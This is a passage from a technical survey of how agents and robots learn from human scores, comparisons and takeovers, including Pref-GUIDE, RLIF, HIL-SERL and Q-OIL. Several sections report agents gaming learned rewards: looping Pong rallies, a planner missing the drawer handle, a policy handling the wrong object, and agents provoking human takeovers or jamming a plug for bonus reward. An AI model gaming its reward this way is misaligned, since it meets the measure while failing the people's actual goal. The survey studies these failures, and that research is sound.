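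Zhang and colleagues examined the reward model's contribution only qualitatively, by checking that its predictions for new attempts looked sensible. A more telling experiment would have the trainer leave after ten minutes and continue training with the task's reward alone. If that agent did as well in the second ten minutes as the one using the reward model, the reward model would be unnecessary. Duke's announcement described training that continues long after a person has grown weary, but the study tested only ten minutes of training without the person.

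### The same play, different scores

A reward model has no consistent target to learn if the trainer's scoring changes during a session. Ji and Chen suspected that GUIDE's trainers, like those of the virtual dog, expected more of an agent as it improved. If a trainer gives +0.6 for wandering into new corridors in the second minute and −0.2 for the same behavior in the eighth, a network trained to predict both scores will settle on a value in between, perhaps +0.2.

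To test their suspicion, Ji and Chen went back to the recordings of all 50 trainers. Each recorded clip consists of three successive images and the agent's actions. They ran the clips through DINO, a pretrained vision network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and drew a map on which similar clips lie close together. If people scored consistently, neighbours on the map would have similar scores. In the mazes they often did not, while in Bowling the mismatch was less obvious. The researchers also took eight clips per game from one trainer and found each clip's nearest neighbour among those at least 100 steps (roughly 50 seconds) away. The paired images look almost identical, but their scores differ widely.

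This is good evidence that the scores are inconsistent but weaker evidence that people's standards drift. Inattention would produce the same inconsistency, and so would a delay correction that fits the trainer badly. Establishing drift would require a trend, with scores for similar play falling over time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the same ambiguity. In it, 404 people answered repeated moral dilemmas about patients in three or more sessions. Their answers were less stable for dilemmas that involved more trade-offs and for those they found difficult. Models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions also differed more when the sessions were further apart. Unstable answers to hard dilemmas look like noise, while differences that grow with time look more like a real change of mind. A method for training agents should average out noise but follow real changes,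 because a trainer who has raised her standards wants the agent to meet the new ones.

One way to cope is to change the rating scale as the agent improves. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people rate stretches of behaviour, for example as bad, neutral or good. While the agent performs poorly, the method distinguishes several grades of bad, and it merges them once better behaviour appears. The reward model learns only from the order of the grades. In each training step, the method draws one stretch from every grade, ranks the stretches by predicted reward and penalises the model for departures from the human ranking.

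### Turning scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen's remedy, Pref-GUIDE, keeps the live scoring but trains the reward model on comparisons between clips. They assume that a trainer's standard barely changes within five seconds. Each five-second window contains ten clips, which form 45 pairs. For each pair of clips A and B, Pref-GUIDE assigns a label y, which is 1 if A scored higher and 0 if B did. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie and y is 0.5. The window then moves forward by one clip.

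Because the windows overlap, 1,200 scores yield nearly 11,000 different pairs. These pairs add no information to the scores. The conversion discards the comparisons that Ji and Chen distrust, such as those between scores from minute two and minute eight.

Suppose the trainer scores dawdling 0.1 and exploring 0.6 in minute two, then scores exploring −0.2 and heading straight to the treasure 0.4 in minute eight. The raw scores rank early exploring (0.6) above heading for the treasure (0.4). Comparisons within each window rank heading for the treasure first, exploring second and dawdling third, which is presumably the order she intends.

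The reward model then learns from the pairs through the usual formula for comparisons, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the predicted probability that the trainer prefers A, training reduces

L = −Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

summed over all pairs. A pair in which the model puts A one point ahead adds 0.31 to the loss if A did score higher, 1.31 if B did and 0.81 if they tied. A tie adds least when the two predictions are equal.

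P depends only on the difference between the two predicted rewards, so adding the same amount to every clip's reward does not change it. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a person comparing two poor performances cannot express that both are poor. The lack of a fixed zero point matters when the reward model's output is added to a task reward of −1 per step, because a constant bonus of 1 per step would cancel the penalty for being slow. Engineers therefore have to set the zero point and the scale separately, for example by normalising the predictions.

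Ji and Chen did not bring the trainers back. They took each trainer's agent as it stood at the end of the guided phase, trained a new reward model on that trainer's old scores, and let the agent continue for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes. GUIDE's reward model and Pref-GUIDE's therefore started with the same agents, and any difference between them comes from the reward model. (Neither study reports a guided agent that continued on the task's reward alone, so the reward model's total contribution remains unknown.)

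In the individual version of Pref-GUIDE, each agent learns from its own trainer's scores. With the 15 trainers who did best on the tests, this version clearly beat GUIDE in all three games, but with all 50 trainers it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing scores within a short window helps little if the trainer wasn't paying attention then. Among the top 15, performance dropped when the researchers removed either the window or the margin for ties.

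### Fifty trainers and 500 minutes

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the feedback of all 50 trainers. Ji and Chen first train a separate reward model for each person. Every model then scores both clips in every pair, including pairs from other trainers' agents, and its scores give a vote of 1 for A, 0 for B or 0.5 for a near tie. The new label is the average vote. If 30 models rate A higher, 10 rate B higher and 10 rate them nearly equal, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. A final reward model learns from these averaged labels. Trainers never see each other's agents, so the votes are predictions of what each person would have preferred.

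Voting gave the best results in all three games. In the two mazes it beat the expert-designed reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper bound. Voting worked about as well with all 50 trainers as with the best 15. Ji and Chen also trained one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. That did better than voting in Bowling but not in the mazes, where they think conflicting labels for similar play interfered.

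The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30 per cent of the trainers, yet their models supplied between 29 and 30 per cent of the winning votes. If those models had been much noisier than the others, they should have been on the losing side more often. Perhaps most pairs were easy enough for any trainer's model to get right, or perhaps the tests measure something that matters for live scoring but much less for ranking two neighbouring clips.

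All this takes more human time than "ten minutes" suggests. Fifty people at ten minutes each make 500 person-minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes, for each maze. Each person watched only briefly and they could all work at once, so nobody's attention had to last. But a team that plans for a single trainer and ten minutes will get the individual version, with its dependence on who that trainer happens to be. Pooling is easier to justify when many agents will train on the result. (Chen's laboratory has also studied the opposite arrangement, one person guiding several robots, in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, published in 2025.)

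### When the reward model stops learning

After the trainers leave, the agent keeps learning from a reward model that no longer changes. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward, and the model may mistakenly give high reward to some of the many behaviours that nobody scored. An agent that settles on one of these behaviours is *exploiting* the reward model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents with a reward model learned from people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer. With 700 answers, agents learned simulated robot tasks nearly as well as with the true reward. For Atari games, contractors gave 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which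 had no programmed reward, in less than an hour. People normally keep answering while the agent trains, so they always judge recent behaviour, but the researchers also tested what happens without fresh labels.

The researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training and none later. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over. The labels came from a program that read the true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The labels were correct but covered only a beginner's play, and the reward model had learned only part of what matters in the game.

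Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the frozen model under more favourable conditions. They took reward models from the end of successful runs in nine games, so that the labels covered good play as well as bad, and used them to train new agents from scratch. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed as the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, such episodes were only temporary, because a judge could mark down a new trick as soon as it became common.

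Human judges created another problem in these games by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. GUIDE's trainers apparently rewarded exploration too, with better results. One reason may be that GUIDE keeps the task's own reward and a short time limit, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' agents received no game reward.

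Ibarz and colleagues also trained their agents for much longer. Their agents took 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play, while Pref-GUIDE's agents continued for 50 minutes at most. An agent has far less opportunity to find a loophole in 50 minutes. Ji and Chen's results are encouraging for short periods of further training, but they don't show how long an agent can safely keep training with a frozen reward model.

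However, exploitation doesn't always take weeks. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots that plan with a learned reward model instead of training on it. Their planner starts from a policy that was cloned from demonstrations and opens a drawer in simulation every time. At each step, the planner generates 256 noisy variations of the policy's plan for the next 20 steps, scores them with the reward model, and executes the first action of a weighted average of the variations. A harder search gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans.

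One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips for the drawer task. A reward model trained on these labels predicted withheld judgements with 97 per cent accuracy, the highest of any reward model the researchers trained. But with hard search, the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. In one recorded run, it made the pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Across the tasks in the study, harder search reduced the true return by up to 76 per cent.

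The problem did not show in the accuracy figure because the withheld clips resembled the training clips. Another reward model for the drawer, trained on 500 labels from a program, got 88 per cent of withheld pairs right, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. GUIDE's check on withheld attempts has the same limitation because those attempts all come from the guided phase.

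Bakshi and Bose also worked out how much search a flawed reward model can support. Let σ be the spread of its errors across the candidate plans, and let s measure how far the planner departs from giving every plan equal weight. If the model predicts a gain of Δ̂ over equal weighting, the gain that the planner can guarantee is

Δ̂ − σ · s

Spreading the weight evenly over the best k of N plans gives s = √(N/k − 1). Suppose the model's scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and its errors have a spread of 0.5. Averaging the best 128 of 256 plans gives s = 1 and a predicted gain of 0.8, of which 0.3 is guaranteed. Picking the single best plan raises the predicted gain to about 2.8, but it also raises s to 16, and the guarantee falls to −5.2. That is the worst case, however. In a window-opening task, hard search helped with every number of labels the researchers tried.

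Ties were a bigger problem than mistakes in the human labels for the drawer. The labeller could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. When the researchers ordered each of the 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. When they left out the 55 close pairs, it never opened the drawer. A planner mostly chooses between plans that are nearly equal, so it needs comparisons between such plans.

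That is a concern for Pref-GUIDE, which treats close scores as ties. Doing so helped in Ji and Chen's tests, probably because small differences between live scores are mostly noise. But as the agent improves, more of its choices will be close, and the reward model has learned the least about those.

Bakshi and Bose used simulated tasks and small reward models, and they provided the human labels themselves. A related problem has also occurred on a physical robot, where the success rate did not reveal it. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Success at opening a drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same effect appeared with a second reward model and on the real robot. Fine-tuning replaces low-scoring behaviour with higher-scoring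 behaviour, and handling the wrong object can score higher than an ordinary failure, even if a true success scores higher still.

### Bringing the person back

Some researchers try to reduce the problem by changing the algorithm. *PAWS* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the behaviour a reward model learned from and the behaviour the agent later tries. It updates the policy on whole stretches of behaviour, which are also what people compare, rather than relying on a predicted reward for each step.

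In Bakshi and Bose's tests, labeling clips of the planner's own behavior helped most. They used half of their 500 labels on old clips and half on clips of the planner using the first reward model. The true return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, still below the 898 that the cloned policy reached on its own. When they also lowered the score of plans on which five reward models disagreed, the return reached 975, about what 2,000 labels on old clips had achieved. A program supplied the labels, but at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would need 13 to 21 minutes for the 250 new comparisons.

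It also matters who checks the reward model. Bakshi and Bose had a person compare 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans, and used the person's agreement with the reward model to decide how hard to search. The robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when the checker was the person who had labelled the training clips, and in all 10 when it was the other researcher, though in those runs the planner barely searched. Both checkers called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which made the agreement on the remaining pairs look better than it was. Correcting for this raised the first checker's result to 10 of 10 as well. Even so, people cannot detect a bias in a reward model if they share it. The pooled judgements in Pref-GUIDE Voting may offer some protection, because one trainer's peculiarities are unlikely to recur in most of the other 49.

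A trainer could also reduce her feedback gradually. Christiano and colleagues made the rate of label requests inversely proportional to the training time so far, so each doubling of the training time required the same number of labels. If a GUIDE trainer scored continuously for the first ten minutes and then followed this schedule until the end of the hour, she would score for another 10 × ln 6, or about 18, minutes. This calculation is untested, since neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE brought its trainers back. But she could do the extra scoring from recordings of the agent's latest attempts, so she would not have to watch for the whole hour.

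## How does an agent learn from a person who briefly takes over?

An agent learns from a score how well it is doing, but it still has to find a better action by itself. A person who takes the controls also demonstrates a better action. Suppose the robot arm keeps shoving its plug against the rim of the socket. The operator picks up a 3D mouse, and her commands replace the policy's. She backs the plug off, lines it up with the socket and lets go of the mouse, and the policy continues from there. She may do this several times in one attempt or not at all. The program records every state, the action the arm carried out, and whether the operator or the policy chose it.

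The operator's movements show the agent a way out of the jam, and the moment she took over suggests that something had gone wrong shortly before. While she left the mouse alone, she presumably saw nothing to correct. Some methods rely on her skill at the controls, others on her timing or constant attention.

### Copying the correction

The oldest approach is to copy what the person does. Behaviour cloning, which copies complete demonstrations, tends to break down over long tasks. A small mistake takes a robot arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a larger mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore collected the expert's advice in the states the learner itself reaches.

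DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, first trains a policy on demonstrations. It then runs the policy, has the expert label each state the policy visited with the action she would have taken, adds these labels to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. After several rounds, the data cover the mistakes the policy tends to make. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. A person provided the steering labels for a racing game, but the labels for Super Mario Bros. came from a planning program, which can label far more states than a person could.

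People find labelling awkward when the agent is a moving car. In the simplest form of DAgger, the learner keeps control while the expert steers, so the expert's steering has no effect on the car. In a variant, the car follows either the learner's or the expert's command at each step, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both arrangements spoil the data. People steer by feeling how the car responds, and a car that responds to them only some of the time feels sluggish, so they over-correct.

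In HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger"), the person takes over when the car enters a situation she considers unsafe, keeps full control until it is safe again, and then hands control back. Only her actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car roughly every 30 metres. Every policy started from 10,000 recorded driver actions, followed by five rounds of up to 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger's performance became erratic in the later rounds. Under DAgger, the driver's chance of controlling the car at each step started at 85 per cent and fell by 15 per cent of its value each round, reaching 44 per cent in the fifth. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag in the controls made the driver's recorded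 actions worse. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer than 2,000 new actions because the driver seldom needed to take over.

HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did by itself, so the agent can learn how to free a jammed plug but not that shoving it was a mistake. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid getting so close.

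### Learning from when the person steps in

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses the moments when the person does nothing. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that whatever the expert lets pass is good enough. It turns each recorded step into a constraint on the learner's action values. An action she let pass must have a value above some threshold, an action that made her take over must have a value below it, and while she is in control, her action must rank above the alternatives. The learner only needs to find the limits of what she tolerates, whereas learning the best action everywhere would require her advice everywhere.

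On a real and a simulated driving task, Expert Intervention Learning learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. The expert also had to watch the rest of the training, because the method treats every step where she doesn't intervene as approved. If she looks away while the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the car learns that driving there is acceptable. TAMER, by contrast, learns nothing from steps where the person gives no feedback.

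RLIF, the method of Luo, Dong and colleagues, bases the reward on when the person takes over. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on these rewards. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.90, so the agent learns to avoid both the shove that prompted the takeover and the crooked approach before it. The operator's corrective steps go into the data like any others, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

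The method rests on the idea that people can notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors that had separate abilities to judge and to act. At each step, the supervisor compared its own action with the agent's. It stepped in with a probability of around 95 per cent if

Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

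where Q_ref is the supervisor's estimate of action values and δ is how much worse an action it tolerates. In a simulated walking task, one supervisor was a good judge but a poor walker, scoring about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. RLIF's agent reached 103 with its help and HG-DAgger's reached 12. When the same supervisor stepped in at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19.

The paper's theory agrees. Let V\* be the return of the best possible policy, V_act the return from the supervisor's own actions, and V_judge the return of the policy that the supervisor uses as its standard. Apart from an error term that grows with δ, the agent's shortfall is at most

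min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act)

for RLIF, but V\* − V_act for DAgger. A clumsy supervisor limits an agent that copies, while RLIF's agent can also benefit from good judgement.

With a real person supervising, RLIF taught a robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes, including resets and pauses, the arm succeeded every time. However, the agent receives no reward for completing the task. An arm that hovers above the hole receives a reward of 0, the same as one that inserts the peg, so the method works only if the operator also takes over when the arm stalls.

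### Raising the value of the person's actions

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that an agent given +1 for each step under human control learned nothing useful, however much help it received. It could earn the reward only while a person was driving, so it kept misbehaving to make the person take over. Giving −1 for the action that the person had overridden was not possible either, because the usual update needs the state that followed an action, and the car never carried out the overridden one.

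Their method, proxy value propagation, sets the action values directly. When the agent wants to take action a_n and the person takes a_h instead, training reduces

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

so the person's action moves towards a value of +1 and the agent's towards −1. For all steps, including those the person let pass, training also reduces

(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, b))²

which is the standard update with the reward left out. If lining up the plug has a value of 1, a movement that leads there is worth 0.99, and the one before it 0.98. These values do not add up over time, as a reward of +1 at every step would. Some credit still reaches the wrong step, though. The movement that brought the plug to the point of takeover is also worth 0.99, because a highly valued action is available from there.

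Peng and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with a person at the keyboard. After 40,000 steps, the agent reached its destination in 86 per cent of tests on new roads, compared with 4.5 per cent for HG-DAgger and 22 per cent for the new method without its second formula. TD3, a standard algorithm that learns alone, reached 70 per cent after a million steps, but it crashed about 1,740 times during training, compared with 77 for the new method. The comparison with HG-DAgger is less certain than the gap suggests, because the researchers had limited human time and repeated the rival human-guided methods fewer times. The guidance was also not sparse, since the person was in control for 37 per cent of the steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the agent learned to drive in 16 minutes with the person in control for only 6 per cent of the steps.

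How the agent moves also affects how well people can supervise it. Learning agents often add random noise to their actions to explore, but Peng and colleagues' participants found the jittery driving tiring to monitor and hard to correct, so the researchers removed the noise. When they tried a noisy policy in a second simulator, people had to take control nearly twice as much, and the success rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent.

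### HIL-SERL: corrections as experience

HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues used to train their assembly robots, adds no reward or penalty for takeovers. It stores the operator's corrections as experience and estimates their value from the task reward.

To train the classifier that gives this reward, the operator steers the arm for about five minutes, collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier learns to distinguish success from failure in camera images, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The operator then records the initial demonstrations.

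Two programs run side by side during training. One moves the arm, using the latest policy or the operator's commands. The other improves the policy using data from two replay buffers and regularly sends the first program a new version. The demonstration buffer starts with the recorded demonstrations, and the practice buffer starts empty. The agent's own steps go only into the practice buffer, while the operator's corrections go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers.

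This gives a few corrections a large influence on training. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 demonstrated steps and 500 corrected ones, and the practice buffer holds 20,000 steps, including the same 500. The program then draws each corrected step nearly eight times as often as each step the agent took on its own.

With each batch, the program updates two networks. The critic, Q_φ, estimates action values, and its parameters φ change so as to reduce

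L_Q(φ) = E[(Q_φ(s, a) − (r + γ · E[Q_φ̄(s′, a′)]))²]

Here E stands for an average, and a′ is an action that the current policy might choose in the next state. Q_φ̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady. The policy π_θ, also called the actor, changes so as to reduce

L_π(θ) = −E[Q_φ(s, a) + α · H(π_θ(· | s))]

where the policy itself chooses the actions a. It therefore shifts towards actions that the critic values highly. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and the weight α adjusts automatically to keep some exploration going. Where the task involves grasping, a separate critic decides whether to open or close the gripper or leave it alone.

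Neither formula has a term for copying the operator. If she frees the plug by a roundabout route and the attempt succeeds, her steps gain value, but a shorter route the agent finds later gains more because of discounting. Policies trained with HG-DAgger to copy a comparable number of corrections succeeded about half as often on average.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly carrying the arm all the way to success, particularly early in training, because the critic then overestimates values and learning can become unstable. The critic is supposed to estimate what the *policy* would achieve from each state. Judging by its formula, it overestimates probably because, after a long rescue, its only examples of escaping the jam come from the operator and end in a reward. If her rescue takes 50 steps, the jam appears to be worth about 0.61. If the policy would manage the same rescue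 only one time in ten, the true value is about 0.06. Until the training data include enough of the policy's own failures there, the critic overestimates the value of both the jam and the shove that led to it.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that real robots kept returning to bad positions even after repeated corrections. They attribute this partly to the mismatch between the person's behaviour and the policy's, and partly to networks that train much faster than new data arrive.

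HIL-SERL's operators got the best results by making short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. They used long interventions at first, when the policy could do little by itself, and shortened them as it improved. The warning against long interventions therefore applies only to using them habitually.

### What people do when they take over

All these methods make assumptions about people, and researchers often test the methods with simulated supervisors that behave as assumed. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked some of these assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people used to steering robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. People controlled around 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded over the 24 runs. The researchers judged each action using the action values of a strong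 policy they trained for that task.

The simulated supervisors in the RLIF experiments stepped in when the agent's current action was bad. Real people didn't behave that way. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What distinguished these moments was a lack of progress. If V\*(s) is the value of a state by the researchers' yardstick, then

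V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k})

measures how much closer to success the robot has come in the last k steps. People tended to take over when this number was flat or falling. The version that best matched their behaviour looked back nine steps and used a negative threshold, so it usually waited until the robot had lost ground.

Lack of progress is still a weak predictor of when people intervene. On held-out data, a model based on progress identified 61 per cent of the steps at which people intervened, but people intervened at only 17.5 per cent of the steps where it predicted they would. A model based on the current action did worse, at 45 and 11 per cent respectively.

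People's corrections were also poorer than most methods assume. After a corrective action, the robot was on average 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. Choosing between the two actions at random would pick the better one 50 per cent of the time.

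This measure is somewhat unfair to people because it compares their actions with one policy's way of doing the task. Someone who grasps an object from the left when the reference policy prefers the right may score lower even if their plan is good. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences, since people and the final policies succeeded about equally often but preferred different actions.

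Even so, the figures pose a difficulty for methods that treat every correction as right. HG-DAgger would copy all these actions. Proxy value propagation would give the worse action +1 and the better one −1 in 30 to 48 per cent of cases. RLIF does not depend on the quality of the correction, but it penalises a step that is usually no worse than those before it, so the agent needs many takeovers to learn where the problem began.

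### Rewarding the rescue without rewarding the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues' proposed method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore and adds a small bonus to the reward for every corrected step. Peng and colleagues' experience shows that such a bonus can be dangerous, and a simplified version of the plug task shows why.

Suppose the plug can be in three states: above the socket, jammed against the rim, or lined up. From above the socket, the agent can either line the plug up or shove it and jam it. When the plug jams, the operator takes over and lines it up. Pushing the lined-up plug into the socket earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the operator's correction earns a bonus of 0.5.

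Without the bonus, the correction is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Lining the plug up at the start is also worth 0.9, while the shove is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because it adds a step. With the bonus, a single critic values the correction at 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. It passes this value back to the previous step, so the shove is now worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. That is more than the 0.9 for lining the plug up, so the agent learns to jam the plug on purpose.

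Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic, which still assigns the correction a value of 1.4. But the shove gets a value of 0.81, which is 0.9 times the *task* critic's value for the correction.

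| Action | Task reward only | One critic with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line up at the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shove at the start | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Operator's correction of the jam | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Even a small bonus can cause trouble. In this example, a single critic assigns the shove a higher value than the alternative once the bonus exceeds 1 − γ. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which puts this threshold at 0.01, below their usual bonus of 0.025. In their simulated tasks, a single critic did worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

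Q-OIL also uses a bonus to push the policy slightly towards copying the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, corrected steps make up a smaller share of the stored data, so the bonus gradually has less influence.

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, its success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the simulated tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. This is weak evidence about their eventual performance, since RLIF had mastered its peg task and HIL-SERL its assembly tasks with more practice or different operators.

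The researchers also applied Q-OIL to a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They left the model unchanged and trained a small second policy to adjust its movements. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the best rival method, which combines reinforcement learning with copying. The operator intervened 17 times during Q-OIL's training and 36 times during the rival's. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the rival, a difference that could easily be chance.

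Other recent systems combine the same methods differently. *Res-HIL* (2026) also trains small adjustments to a fixed policy, but it uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and trains the adjustments directly on the operator's actions. *OHP-RL* uses the corrections as a reference to steer each policy update, and their influence depends on the robot's state.

The human study also gives reason to doubt tests with simulated people. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the six methods under several kinds of simulated supervisor. HIL-SERL did better with a supervisor that stepped in at random, and HG-DAgger did better with one that reacted to bad actions. Only the supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as real people. The match is encouraging, but the researchers had fitted this supervisor to data from their own earlier participants, so it needs testing with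 other people and robots.

### Novices, experts and unsteady timing

Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants knew how to steer a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some background and 5 experienced operators. Everyone watched the same recording of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems, and could intervene once in each system by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what happened next.

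Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. The experienced operators also placed their points more consistently, usually directing the robot away from the trouble. The robot explored more ground after their help than it did alone, but it did not explore significantly more after the novices' help, and in some cases it explored less. In one scenario, where the robot had little difficulty until near the end, it did better without any human help.

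Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2, although only 19 of the 27 participants answered. The differences between the groups are also less certain than the paper's p-values suggest, because the analysis treats each of a person's four attempts as if it came from a different person.

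The robot in this study did not learn, but the results suggest how a nervous supervisor might affect one that does. If she steps in before the robot has had a chance to recover, RLIF penalises behaviour that would have worked, and Expert Intervention Learning labels it as not good enough. With HIL-SERL, the robot only misses the chance to learn whether the behaviour would have worked.

Even one person's timing of takeovers varies. For GAINS, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had two operators watch each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and mark when they would take over. More than half of their interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. An agent that receives −1 just before each takeover would therefore get the penalty for different steps, even if it behaved identically each time.

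GAINS learns the spread of returns an action could lead to, instead of a single average. Suppose one action always leads to a return of 5, while another is equally likely to lead to 9 if the operator doesn't intervene or 1 if she takes over. Both average 5. GAINS compares the lower ends of the two ranges and picks the first action, which is less likely to need a rescue. It also discards the highest estimates during training, to counter the overestimation that long rescues can cause. Its success rate was 22 per cent higher than RLIF's.

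Taking over a humanoid robot is also difficult because the operator has to match its posture first. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A motion-capture operator with a virtual-reality headset then aligns her body and hands with the robot's, and the supervisor switches control to her. Even skilled operators hesitated at first or pulled the hand back before making any progress.

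ROVE separates this period of adjustment from the recovery that follows. It also estimates the value of a state from the better outcomes in the data rather than from the average. If V is the current estimate and V̂ the value that a recorded attempt suggests, training reduces

|τ − 1[V̂ < V]| · (V̂ − V)²

where the bracket is 1 if V̂ is below V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, this gives the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it. Suppose half the recoveries from a certain state are hesitant, with a return of −300, and half are clean, with −100. The average is −200, but ROVE's estimate with τ = 0.9 would be −120. By that standard the hesitant movements look worse than expected, and the robot learns to favour the others.

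The robot practised wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the corrections including the hesitation, performed worse on both tasks than its starting policy. Over three rounds of practice and intervention, ROVE raised the success rate from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster task.

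## How much human time do real robots need?

HIL-SERL, which stores an operator's corrections as experience, has become the standard baseline for newer methods. Luo and colleagues released its results in 2024 and published them in *Science Robotics* in 2025. They trained twelve policies from scratch for jobs such as pressing a memory card into a motherboard, joining the panels of an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt over two pulleys. Eleven policies trained for 1 to 2.5 hours, and the timing belt policy trained for 6. All twelve then succeeded in every one of their 100 test trials.

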